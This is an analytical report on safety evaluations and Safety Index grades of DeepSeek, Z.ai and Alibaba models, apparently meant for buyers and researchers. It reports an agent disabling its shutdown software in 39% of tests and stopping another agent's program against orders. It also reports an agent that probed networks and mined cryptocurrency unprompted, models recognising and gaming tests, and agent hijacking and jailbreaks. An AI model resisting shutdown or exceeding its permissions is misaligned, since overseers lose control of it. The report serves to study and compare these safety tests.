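| Virology refusal | Answering hazardous virology questions | 100 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
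| Miscalibration | Confidence that doesn't match accuracy | 57.1 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 32.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 54.6 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| TextQuests Harm | Needless harm in adventure games | 26.2 | 22.0 | 17.2 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 have almost the same HELM Safety average, 0.80 and 0.81, but they lost points mostly on different tests. Most of the points V4 Pro lost were on jailbreaks and stereotypes. GLM-5.1 got full marks on stereotypes and lost points mainly on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

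The XSTest result may also explain Z.ai's 0.94 on AIR-Bench, the highest score in the Index. All 5,694 requests in AIR-Bench are improper, so a model that is too quick to refuse will do well. However, GLM-5.1 also did worse than any other company's model at refusing the plainly harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests, which weakens this explanation.

The BBQ scores may be misleading because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly, so a model can fail by wording its answers differently. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00, which is implausible as a measure of prejudice, and its published HELM Safety average of 0.87 matches its individual test scores only if that zero is excluded. If DeepSeek's 0.49 has a similar cause, that score understates V4 Pro's performance. V4 Pro averages 0.885 on the other four HELM Safety tests, compared with 0.765 for GLM-5.1.

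The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected". Its HELM Safety average of 0.98 is the highest in the Index, just above OpenAI's 0.97 and Anthropic's 0.96, and only Anthropic did better on TrustLLM. The praise fits Alibaba's record on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, but it fits less well with the tests of honesty and deception, where Alibaba's Qwen did worse than both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models.

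The reviewers also credited Alibaba with "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", probably because of an incident its own researchers described in a paper. During a routine training run, an experimental Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks, connected to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The company's firewall detected this before the research team did. The panel accepted that Alibaba had "properly addressed it".

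DeepSeek's D- is harder to explain from the benchmarks. The reviewers judged its results much worse than most companies', yet they are close to those of Google DeepMind, which got a C:

| | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |

The rest of the gap must come from the other five indicators. DeepSeek releases its best model's weights with nothing to stop users removing the safeguards, while Google DeepMind keeps its own private. DeepSeek also left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million records, including users' chats. The security firm Wiz found the database and tried to contact DeepSeek. The database was secured within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied.

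Another indicator, military use, probably explains little of the difference between the Chinese companies' grades. American officials accuse all three of supporting the Chinese military, though Z.ai and Alibaba deny it. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

### Fangcun's shutdown tests

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, as an agent carrying out tasks by itself with software tools. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

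In shutdown tests, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down 39% of the time when it was warned only that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model apparently prioritizes finishing its task unless told otherwise, so developers who build agents on it should include an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

That may not be enough. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade it to interfere. The 2% figure implies at least 40 or so tests, but it could represent a single failure if there were not many more.

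Concordia AI found a similar rate, 40%, in V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails. The two figures come from different models and tests, so neither exactly confirms the other. But Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, where any company filters would have been on, and the model still disabled the shutdown software. A filter that catches requests about weapons might not detect an agent doing something it shouldn't.

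Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, while Concordia AI worked for a fee. Both found that DeepSeek's newer models were safer than its earlier ones, so the fee is less likely to have influenced Concordia AI's conclusion on that point.

According to AsiaOne, Fangcun ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, but the update came out on 17 October. Before then, Fangcun must have tested something else, perhaps the older models in its comparison.

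### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has evaluated both Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. The testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on CAISI's own servers without adding any filters. They warn that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

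The assessment covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an e-mail. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with e-mails, calendars and documents. For each situation it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of those succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones.

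GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose, although each task could run to 300 messages. Its safeguards seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on the work involved. A joint British and American evaluation found the same gap in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which, according to CAISI, did not refuse such work either.

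GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4, but many more than the American models. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answer is right, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would score as badly as one that gave instructions that work.

CAISI also estimates each model's capability, using a method from the statistics of school exams that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when θ and δ are equal. CAISI's charts rescale ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

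By this method, GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. In a separate evaluation in April, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Both figures measure capability, not safety, so combining them with the refusal results wouldn't give a valid ranking of how careful the companies are.

CAISI, a US government agency, has an obvious interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. Its announcement of the 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models stressed possible risks to national security. But its 2026 assessment reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat the public parts of the work. Outsiders can't exactly repeat the hijacking, hacking-refusal and biology tests, because those questions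 are private.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which also published the industry's safety commitments, tested 15 open-source coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025. It is the only tester discussed here whose sample included only these three companies' models. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware.

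CAICT rated the overall risk as medium. It rated one model "controllable", the lowest level, three low, nine medium and two high. People without expertise who asked for code in plain language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and resisted only 53.7% of attempts to make them rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, AI Safety in China reported.

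CAICT anonymised most of these results, so they can't be used to rank the three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the tests covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai. Only six of the 15 models fell outside the medium category, so at least three of Alibaba's nine must have been medium risk. The totals alone don't show how the DeepSeek or Z.ai models were rated, and DeepSeek could have had both high-risk models or neither.

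In CAICT's 2026 round, held in June and July, companies registered models for assessment and received certificates. A certificate is useful evidence about the model that earned it, but the lack of one is weaker evidence because developers can choose not to take part.

CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations mostly check compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A good result on a Chinese evaluation and a poor one on an American evaluation can therefore both be accurate. The coding tests are closer to the American evaluations, and Chinese developers did no better on them.

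### A newer index of refusals

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its own Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It is unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's similarly named Index, and it scores models, not companies. The score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques.

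Including harmless requests in the score can change which of two models ranks higher. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 96% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones would score 84. A model that refuses 84% and answers 90% would score 86, though it would score twelve points lower under AIR-Bench's kind of scoring, which counts only harmful requests. GLM-5.1 has a high AIR-Bench score and a low XSTest score, so its rank could fall if harmless requests were included.

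Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models itself, without filters, and tests closed models through their developers' own services. It does this to imitate how a determined person could reach each model. This is a sensible way to judge the risk of misuse, but it puts open-weight models such as V4.1-Flash at a disadvantage against closed ones such as Qwen4-Max when the results are used to compare how much care developers take.

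The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation, privacy and agents that resist shutdown, so a high score would not contradict Fangcun's findings.

### Where the results disagree

The table puts the main instruments side by side.

| Instrument | What it measures | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
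| Current Harms, June 2026 | Benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents and military use | D- | C- | C- |
| HELM Safety, May 2026 | Refusals, bias and needless caution | 0.80 (V4 Pro) | 0.81 (GLM-5.1) | 0.98 (Qwen 3.6 Max preview) |
| AIR-Bench, May 2026 | Refusals only | 0.78 (V4 Pro) | 0.94 (GLM-5.1) | 0.86 (Qwen 3.6 Max preview) |
| CAIS dashboard, five shared tests (lower is better) | Virology refusals, overconfidence, lying, deception and harm in games | 54.1 (V4 Pro) | 50.3 (GLM-5.1) | 56.3 (Qwen 3.6 Max preview) |
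| Fangcun AI, October 2026 | Conduct as an agent | Disabled shutdown software in 39% or 2% of tests (V4.1-Flash-1017) | Not covered | Not covered |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Safeguards and hijacking, without added filters | Answered more biology questions than GLM-5.2 (V4) | Resisted public hijacking attacks; never refused to develop attacks on software (GLM-5.2) | No Qwen model in its table of scores |
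| CAICT, 2025 | Faults and misuse of coding models | Two models, mostly anonymous results | Four models, mostly anonymous results | Nine models, at least three of them medium risk |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Open weights run without filters | Open weights run without filters | Closed models tested through Alibaba's service |

Alibaba scores higher than Z.ai on HELM Safety, but Z.ai scores higher on AIR-Bench. Stanford's researchers tested the same two model versions on both, so the reversal comes mainly from what each benchmark measures. Without XSTest, which includes harmless requests, Alibaba's lead on HELM Safety shrinks from 0.17 to 0.08, so about half of it comes from Z.ai's results on that test. AIR-Bench has no harmless requests.

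Whether Alibaba or DeepSeek ranks higher on the CAIS dashboard depends on the scoring, because Alibaba's published average leaves out one of the six tests.

A third disagreement, about biology, is still unexplained. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models both refused almost none of the dashboard's virology questions, but CAISI found a difference between the two developers. CAISI tested a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, and used different questions, and either change could explain the disagreement. Running the dashboard's virology questions on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, would show which. If GLM-5.2 also refuses almost none of them, the cause is the difference in questions.

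Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. They attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies using different indicators for the same quality, 38% to agencies covering different qualities, and 6% to agencies weighting the qualities differently.

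The AI results fit that pattern fairly well. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench are both meant to measure safe behaviour, but they use different requests, and reweighting AIR-Bench's categories would not show whether a model refuses harmless questions. AI testers also often rate different versions of a model, whereas two agencies rating a car manufacturer in the same year are rating the same firm.

Berg and his colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. The Index's reviewers could do the same across domains, but outsiders can't check because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

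Together, the tests moderately support Z.ai's lead over DeepSeek. Z.ai did better on AIR-Bench, on four of the six CAIS tests and in CAISI's comparison, though its tiny lead on HELM Safety depends on the doubtful BBQ score. The tests don't support a firm order between Z.ai and Alibaba, which is unsurprising given their overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87. Agreement between two rankings of only three companies is weak evidence anyway, since two random rankings would match a sixth of the time.

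None of these tests can confirm or overturn the Fs in Risk Assessment, which concern what the companies tested and published before release.

### Recognised tests, old versions and missing filters

Fangcun and Concordia AI both noticed that DeepSeek's models often seemed to detect when they were being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it treats a shutdown scenario as a puzzle set by the testers. The 39% could therefore be too low or too high.

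Testers can partly check for this by comparing runs in which the model remarks that the situation looks like a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model disables the shutdown software equally often in both, recognising the test probably isn't causing the result. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios could help, but they are expensive to build. Keeping the questions private, as CAISI does, stops a model from memorising the answers but doesn't make an artificial situation look real.

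Test results also go out of date quickly. Five weeks after CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.4 has since replaced GLM-5.3. The July results remain valid for anyone still running GLM-5.2, but they are a poor guide to GLM-5.4, because both the abilities and the safeguards have changed.

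The gap between the models tested and the model now on sale is wider for Alibaba. The detailed scores in the Index come from a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, and CAICT's scores come from coding models released by mid-2025. Alibaba now sells Qwen4-Max. The testing of DeepSeek is more up to date, since Fangcun tested its October update.

Filters are the hardest of the three problems for a buyer. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) raised Concordia AI's findings as a question for companies that prefer to run generative models on their own servers. If a company chose V4 Pro because DeepSeek's own service had refused dangerous requests in a trial, then ran the model on its own servers, it would not get any filters that had blocked some of those requests.

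CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so its results are only a lower bound on how easily someone with the weights could misuse the model. A business that plans to run any of these models itself should test its own installation, with its filters and instructions in place, before relying on anyone else's score.

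## Why grades change between editions, and whether companies respond

DeepSeek's overall grade in the Index went from F to D and back to F within a year. Z.ai's fell to an F, rose to a D, then dropped to a D-. A grade can change because the company did something, the Future of Life Institute changed its method, or reviewers judged similar evidence more harshly or leniently.

| Edition | Zhipu/Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
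|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D (1.11) | Not graded | Not graded |
| Summer 2025 | F (0.62) | F (0.37) | Not graded |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) |
| Summer 2026 | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) |

Letter grades are a poor guide to how much a score has changed. Between the last two editions, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade dropped from C+ to C. Alibaba's score fell by 0.11, but its grade stayed the same.

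### How the method moved

The institute has changed the indicators, the panel or the survey every time.

| Edition | Indicators | Reviewers | Survey questions | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | 85 | Companies that ignored the survey lost one grade step in one domain |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 6 | 34 | Answering the survey became an indicator |
| Winter 2025 | 35 | 8 | 34 | Briefing on Chinese rules added; two robustness tests dropped |
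| Summer 2026 | 37 | 7 | 35 | Indicators on incidents and military use added |

(The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of the Summer 2025 edition, gives 34 indicators, but the full report lists 33.)

Zhipu's score fell from 1.11 to 0.62, while the scores of the other five companies graded both times rose by 0.21 to 0.78. A generally stricter panel therefore can't explain Zhipu's drop. Changes to the indicators are a more likely cause. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Risk Assessment domain included outside researchers' access to released models, which a company that releases its weights can easily provide. The next edition dropped that indicator and added harder ones on elicitation and on independent review of a company's own tests, and Zhipu's grade in the domain fell from D+ to F.

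In the Winter 2025 edition, Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65. They were the two Chinese companies already in the Index, and the other five companies' scores changed by between -0.06 and +0.32. This was the first edition with the briefing on Chinese rules, and Yi Zeng and Sharon Li had joined the panel. The reviewers commended practices that Chinese law requires, such as reporting incidents. Much of that law was already in force when they failed both companies in the summer, so they were probably giving credit for something they had previously overlooked.

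Dropping the robustness tests may have helped DeepSeek too. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute told the company to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. The institute then removed tests by Cisco and the UK's AI Security Institute because it couldn't repeat them on new models. DeepSeek's Current Harms grade rose from D to D+, although the model under review was R1, which had been out since January.

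The institute noted that in those months DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and the company had helped to set standards on those risks. DeepSeek's grade for Information Sharing rose from F to C-, which accounts for at least 0.17 of the 0.65-point rise in its overall score.

### DeepSeek's fall, domain by domain

The Future of Life Institute published domain scores to two decimal places in Winter 2025 but only letter grades in Summer 2026. Because it rounds scores down to a letter grade, each Summer 2026 grade still shows the range the score fell in.

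| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in domain score | What the published findings give as reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D (1.00) | F | Down 0.30 to 1.00 | Little to assess in Summer 2026; in Winter 2025 the institute was already asking for "basic model evaluations" |
| Current Harms | D+ (1.67) | D- | Down 0.67 to 0.97 | Poor benchmark results, for a new model |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0.55) | F | Between down 0.55 and up 0.15 | No framework in either edition |
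| Existential Safety | F (0.00) | F | Unchanged, or up by less than 0.70 | No public strategy in either edition |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.14) | F | Down 0.44 to 1.14 | No whistleblowing policy in either edition |
| Information Sharing | C- (1.74) | D- | Down 0.74 to 1.04 | Credit for work on standards in Winter 2025, not repeated in Summer 2026 |

DeepSeek lost about 3.3 points across the six domains. The only new conduct in these findings is the release of V4, whose test results count toward Current Harms. That domain accounts for 20% to 30% of the fall, and V4 may not explain all of that share. The institute had just added an indicator on safety incidents, which could have given DeepSeek's exposed database more weight in the grade, even though Wiz found the database in January 2025.

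A more generous estimate would also include Information Sharing, bringing the two domains' combined share of the fall to between 43% and 61%. This assumes that DeepSeek's employees went quiet again, but the findings show only that the panel no longer praised them for speaking.

The rest looks like a change in the standard. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored 1.00 for Risk Assessment in Winter 2025, when the institute was urging them to publish basic evaluations. Both failed the domain the following summer, when the institute's staff found no such evaluations for either company's flagship model. DeepSeek may have earned credit for published work on R1 and lost it when V4 replaced that model, but Alibaba's score fell in the same way, so a stricter panel is more likely. The reviewers also changed their attitude to Chinese law. They commended it in December, but by July they were discounting the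 rating because it reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment".

The panel had changed only a little. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined. But in Winter 2025 the institute accepted domain scores from as few as three reviewers, and with so few, one departure can change the average a lot.

Comparing the three Chinese companies helps separate changes they all share from those specific to DeepSeek. The table divides each change in overall score between Current Harms and the other five domains.

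| | Due to Current Harms | Due to the other five domains | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Up 0.12 to 0.17 | Down 0.35 to 0.41 | Down 0.24 |
| Alibaba | Up 0.05 to 0.10 | Down 0.15 to 0.21 | Down 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | Down 0.11 to 0.16 | Down 0.38 to 0.44 | Down 0.55 |

Most of the difference between Z.ai's drop to a D- and DeepSeek's drop to an F comes from Current Harms, where the panel judged the companies' models, incidents and safeguards against misuse. Outside that category, DeepSeek scored barely worse than Z.ai.

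### Z.ai's smaller fall has a clearer cause

In Winter 2025 the reviewers credited Z.ai with being the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. They also credited it with getting outside assessments before putting a model into wide internal use. By Summer 2026 Z.ai had told the institute that it commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Its Risk Assessment score fell from 1.50 to below 0.70, which alone would lower its overall score by 0.13 to 0.25. The overall score fell by 0.24, so this domain could explain anywhere from about half of the decline to all of it.

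Z.ai may have stopped commissioning outside tests, which would matter more than anything on record behind DeepSeek's larger fall. Or it may have decided that its earlier tests didn't count, because the Future of Life Institute had revised its survey questions on outside testing to ask about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company. Z.ai could settle the matter by naming the evaluators it used in 2025.

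### What the companies did next

The institute wants the Index to improve companies' incentives, and its website describes the goal as a "race to the top". It can't fine companies, so it has to rely on reputational pressure. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported in Fortune that DeepSeek had earned some of the worst grades possible for existential safety. The edition Kulp covered was also the one in which DeepSeek got its best overall grade. It is unclear whether such coverage reaches the people who buy from or regulate these companies in China, and it probably has more effect on sales abroad.

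| Company | What the institute asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | The framework it promised at Seoul, and published tests (Summer 2025); a whistleblower policy and better benchmark results (Winter 2025) | Neither framework nor whistleblower policy by June 2026; a better grade for Current Harms; delayed release of weights in August and November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | A framework, published tests and a fix for jailbreaks (Summer 2025); a whistleblower policy and bug bounty (Winter 2025) | No framework, whistleblower policy or bounty by June 2026; Concordia AI's commissioned assessment in November |
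| Alibaba | A framework, basic tests, a whistleblower policy and better benchmark results (Winter 2025) | Neither framework nor whistleblower policy by June 2026; stronger benchmark results and a published account of the ROME incident |

None of the three companies published the document that the institute requested most often, which it asked Z.ai for in three consecutive editions. There is also no good evidence that any of them set up a safety team in response. Reviewers were already giving Z.ai credit for its team in Winter 2025. They first gave Alibaba credit for its team in Summer 2026, but that team may have existed for years.

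For comparison, the institute asked Anthropic in Summer 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had promised to do so by that winter and had published it by the following summer. This is about the clearest example in the Index's history of a company doing what it was asked, but even here California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, gave Anthropic another reason to publish.

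Among the Chinese companies, the best example of a possible similar response is DeepSeek's decision to pay for Concordia AI's tests, because the institute had been asking it for published evaluations since Summer 2025. But DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to list its shares, and investors also like to see an outside assessment.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, about five weeks after the Summer 2026 grades came out, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. It used the two-week delay for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and published the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, and that restriction has no end date.

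The delay let defenders look for flaws before attackers had the model, but it lasted only two weeks, and afterwards anyone could download the weights. In Winter 2025 the reviewers noted that Z.ai had an "unacceptable-risk" threshold, above which it would disclose system prompts to regulators. Z.ai hasn't published the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close GLM-5.3 came to it, or whether any result from those two weeks would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

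Z.ai's staged release came just after the institute had asked the company for a framework, more safety research and a whistleblower policy, so it could have been a response to the Index. But the institute hadn't asked for a staged release, and none of the 37 indicators is about staging, although a reviewer could count it as risk treatment.

Several other explanations fit at least as well, though there is no direct evidence for any of them:

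- **Governments.** In June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of release, citing national security. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop attacks on software in its tests. Z.ai had good reason to expect that officials in Washington and Beijing would look hard at its next model.
- **Overseas customers.** Z.ai already presents itself abroad as the Chinese developer that cares about safety, and a foreign company choosing a coding model might welcome the extra checks.
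- **Investors.** Z.ai's shares had jumped in June when it released GLM-5.2 openly. A short delay let it look careful without giving up the open release that investors had rewarded.
- **Publicity.** A warning that a model is too good at hacking to release at once is also an advertisement. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) covered the delay alongside the company's performance figures, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) did much the same.

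CAISI's report seems more likely than the Index to have influenced Z.ai, because it concerned the ability that Z.ai gave as its reason for waiting. The motive matters less if Z.ai keeps holding back weights. It did so again in November with GLM-5.4, this time without setting a release date, which suggests that the August delay was not a one-off.

### Raising a grade without becoming safer

A company that cared only about its grade could do quite well through paperwork. Three of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern signatures on the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a fourth concerns answering the institute's survey.

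Suppose DeepSeek now gets no credit for these four, reviewers weight all ten equally, and completing each one raises an indicator from an F to an A. Suppose also that DeepSeek publishes a framework as weak as xAI's was in Winter 2025, when xAI scored 0.95 higher than DeepSeek in Safety Frameworks.

| Step, added to those above it | DeepSeek's overall score | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 result | 0.47 | F |
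| Sign three documents | 0.67 | F |
| Answer the survey | 0.74 | D- |
| Publish a weak framework | 0.90 | D- |

Under these assumptions, DeepSeek would overtake Z.ai without changing a model or running a test. The assumptions are generous, since a reviewer can give a signature little credit. But reviewers did raise grades in Summer 2026 for commitments that one of them called generic.

Companies can also game benchmarks. One reviewer warned in Winter 2025 that the results were "sometimes gamed". The institute names its benchmarks in advance, and that winter it told all three Chinese companies to improve their results. Z.ai and Alibaba then got better grades for Current Harms. Their models may have become safer, or may have been trained on questions like those in the tests.

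The usual reply is that even a thin document gives outsiders something to hold the company to. The institute's requests support this. In Summer 2025 it told Zhipu to publish the framework "promised at the AI Summit in Seoul", but it could only advise DeepSeek to develop one. Survey answers have a similar use. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, called the five responses that winter "a win for transparency". Without Z.ai's answers, outsiders would not know that its account of external testing had changed.

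The reply is persuasive only if breaking a promise has consequences. But the institute did not make the Seoul commitments an indicator until Winter 2025, when Z.ai had already gone more than a year without publishing the framework it had promised.

### When to act on a change of grade

A reader can interpret a change in a company's grade by looking at the numerical score before the letter grade, and then at how other companies moved. If most companies with similarly thin evidence moved the same way, the panel or the method is a more likely cause than a change at the company itself.

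The less reviewers know about a company, the larger a score change has to be to mean much. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55 with little known change in its conduct, so a half-point swing is weak evidence of a real change at a company that publishes so little. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved by less than 0.1 between the last two editions, so a half-point fall at one of them would deserve immediate attention.

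A grade change of any size is worth acting on if the reader can name what the company did. Examples include a published framework, a withdrawn promise, a serious incident or an admission like Z.ai's about outside testing, and a reader can act on any of these without waiting for the next edition. A change in Current Harms matters most to a buyer, but only if the grade is based on the model it plans to use. DeepSeek's grade fell from D+ for R1 to D- for V4, so a company still running R1 learned nothing about its own system from the drop.

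## What grades can show about unseen safety spending

The Future of Life Institute says its evidence makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Companies control what they disclose, so the institute chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between them. It had to leave out some important subjects, such as how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft, because companies rarely publish this information.

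### Practice and disclosure

Suppose an assessor gives credit for each good safety practice on a list only if a company both carries it out and discloses it. If the company carries out a share p of the listed practices, and discloses a share d of the ones it carries out, its expected score is p × d.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Practices carried out (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of those disclosed (d) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
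| Expected score (p × d) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Chance that an undisclosed practice exists anyway | 76% | 5% |

Company A does four times as much as company B and gets the same score. The last row is p(1 − d) divided by (1 − pd), the probability that the company does something for which the assessor found no evidence. When an entry on the grading sheet is empty, A is usually doing the work anyway and B almost never is, but the assessor can't tell which kind of company it is grading.

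Since d can't be more than 1, p can't be less than the score, so a high score rules out more values of p than a low one does. Anthropic's overall 2.66 in the Index is 62% of the maximum of 4.3, and DeepSeek's 0.47 is 11%. If the Index worked like the model, Anthropic would carry out at least 62% of the practices and DeepSeek at least 11%, and either company might carry out all of them.

The Index doesn't work quite like this, because reviewers also give credit for test results and signatures. More seriously, the institute can't check companies' claims, and false claims would make even the minimum unreliable. If company B falsely claimed a tenth of the practices it doesn't carry out, its score would rise from 0.16 to 0.24, higher than company A's.

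### What surveys and tests add

A company that answers a survey honestly discloses whether it follows each practice the survey asks about. Suppose the list has 100 practices and the survey covers 25. Company A can say yes to 20 of the 25 and expects credit for 12 of the other 75, so its score doubles to 0.32. Company B can say yes to only five, so its score barely changes, to 0.17.

Five of the nine companies in the Index answered the Summer 2026 survey, and they are also the top five in the ranking. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, though Z.ai is in the top five only because it leads Alibaba by 0.01. Answering may have raised the companies' grades, or companies with more to report may have been more willing to answer. If companies with more to report were more willing to answer, p and d would tend to rise together, and grades would be a better guide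 to practice than the model implies.

Economists have a standard argument that a company's silence about its record is a sign that the record is bad. The company with the best record gains by revealing it, then the next best gains by showing that it isn't one of the worse ones, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument fails if disclosure can harm a company regardless of its record, for example by getting it into trouble with the authorities.

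A black-box test doesn't depend on disclosure, so it could distinguish company A from company B if A's extra work made its models behave better. But it measures results, and the same result can cost very different amounts. Suppose two developers' models give a tester identical answers, each refusing 90% of dangerous requests. One developer might have employed 40 people for a year to write training examples and attack the model, and the other might have employed three, who used public training data and a ready-made filter.

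A model can also get a good result because its abilities are limited. Concordia AI found that the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was less capable of harm than the best open-weight models, and such a model needs less work to make it safe. A model may also do well because it recognised that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

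A bad result is just as hard to interpret. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. DeepSeek may have put little effort into them, or a lot of effort that didn't work.

### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks and kept the results to itself. The report didn't give the scope or timing of the tests. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, relays the report and describes the risks as threats to "public safety and social stability", which could cover political content as well as weapons. A news summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a weaker source but mentions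 self-replication and cyberattacks, which would make these dangerous-capability evaluations.

If the newspaper's report is right, DeepSeek is somewhat like company A, at least for this practice. Nine months later, the Index's staff recorded "No information" on dangerous-capability evaluations of V4. That doesn't contradict the report, which came out before DeepSeek released V4.

DeepSeek may have had political reasons for its silence. Chang and Hsiao write that experts told reporters Beijing's caution about AI risks leads companies to keep information about them confidential. A published finding that a Chinese model is good at hacking could also attract attention in Washington. If reasons like these reduce disclosure at every Chinese developer, they distort comparisons with American companies more than comparisons among DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. But Z.ai answered the survey under the same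 authorities, so political reasons can't fully explain DeepSeek's silence.

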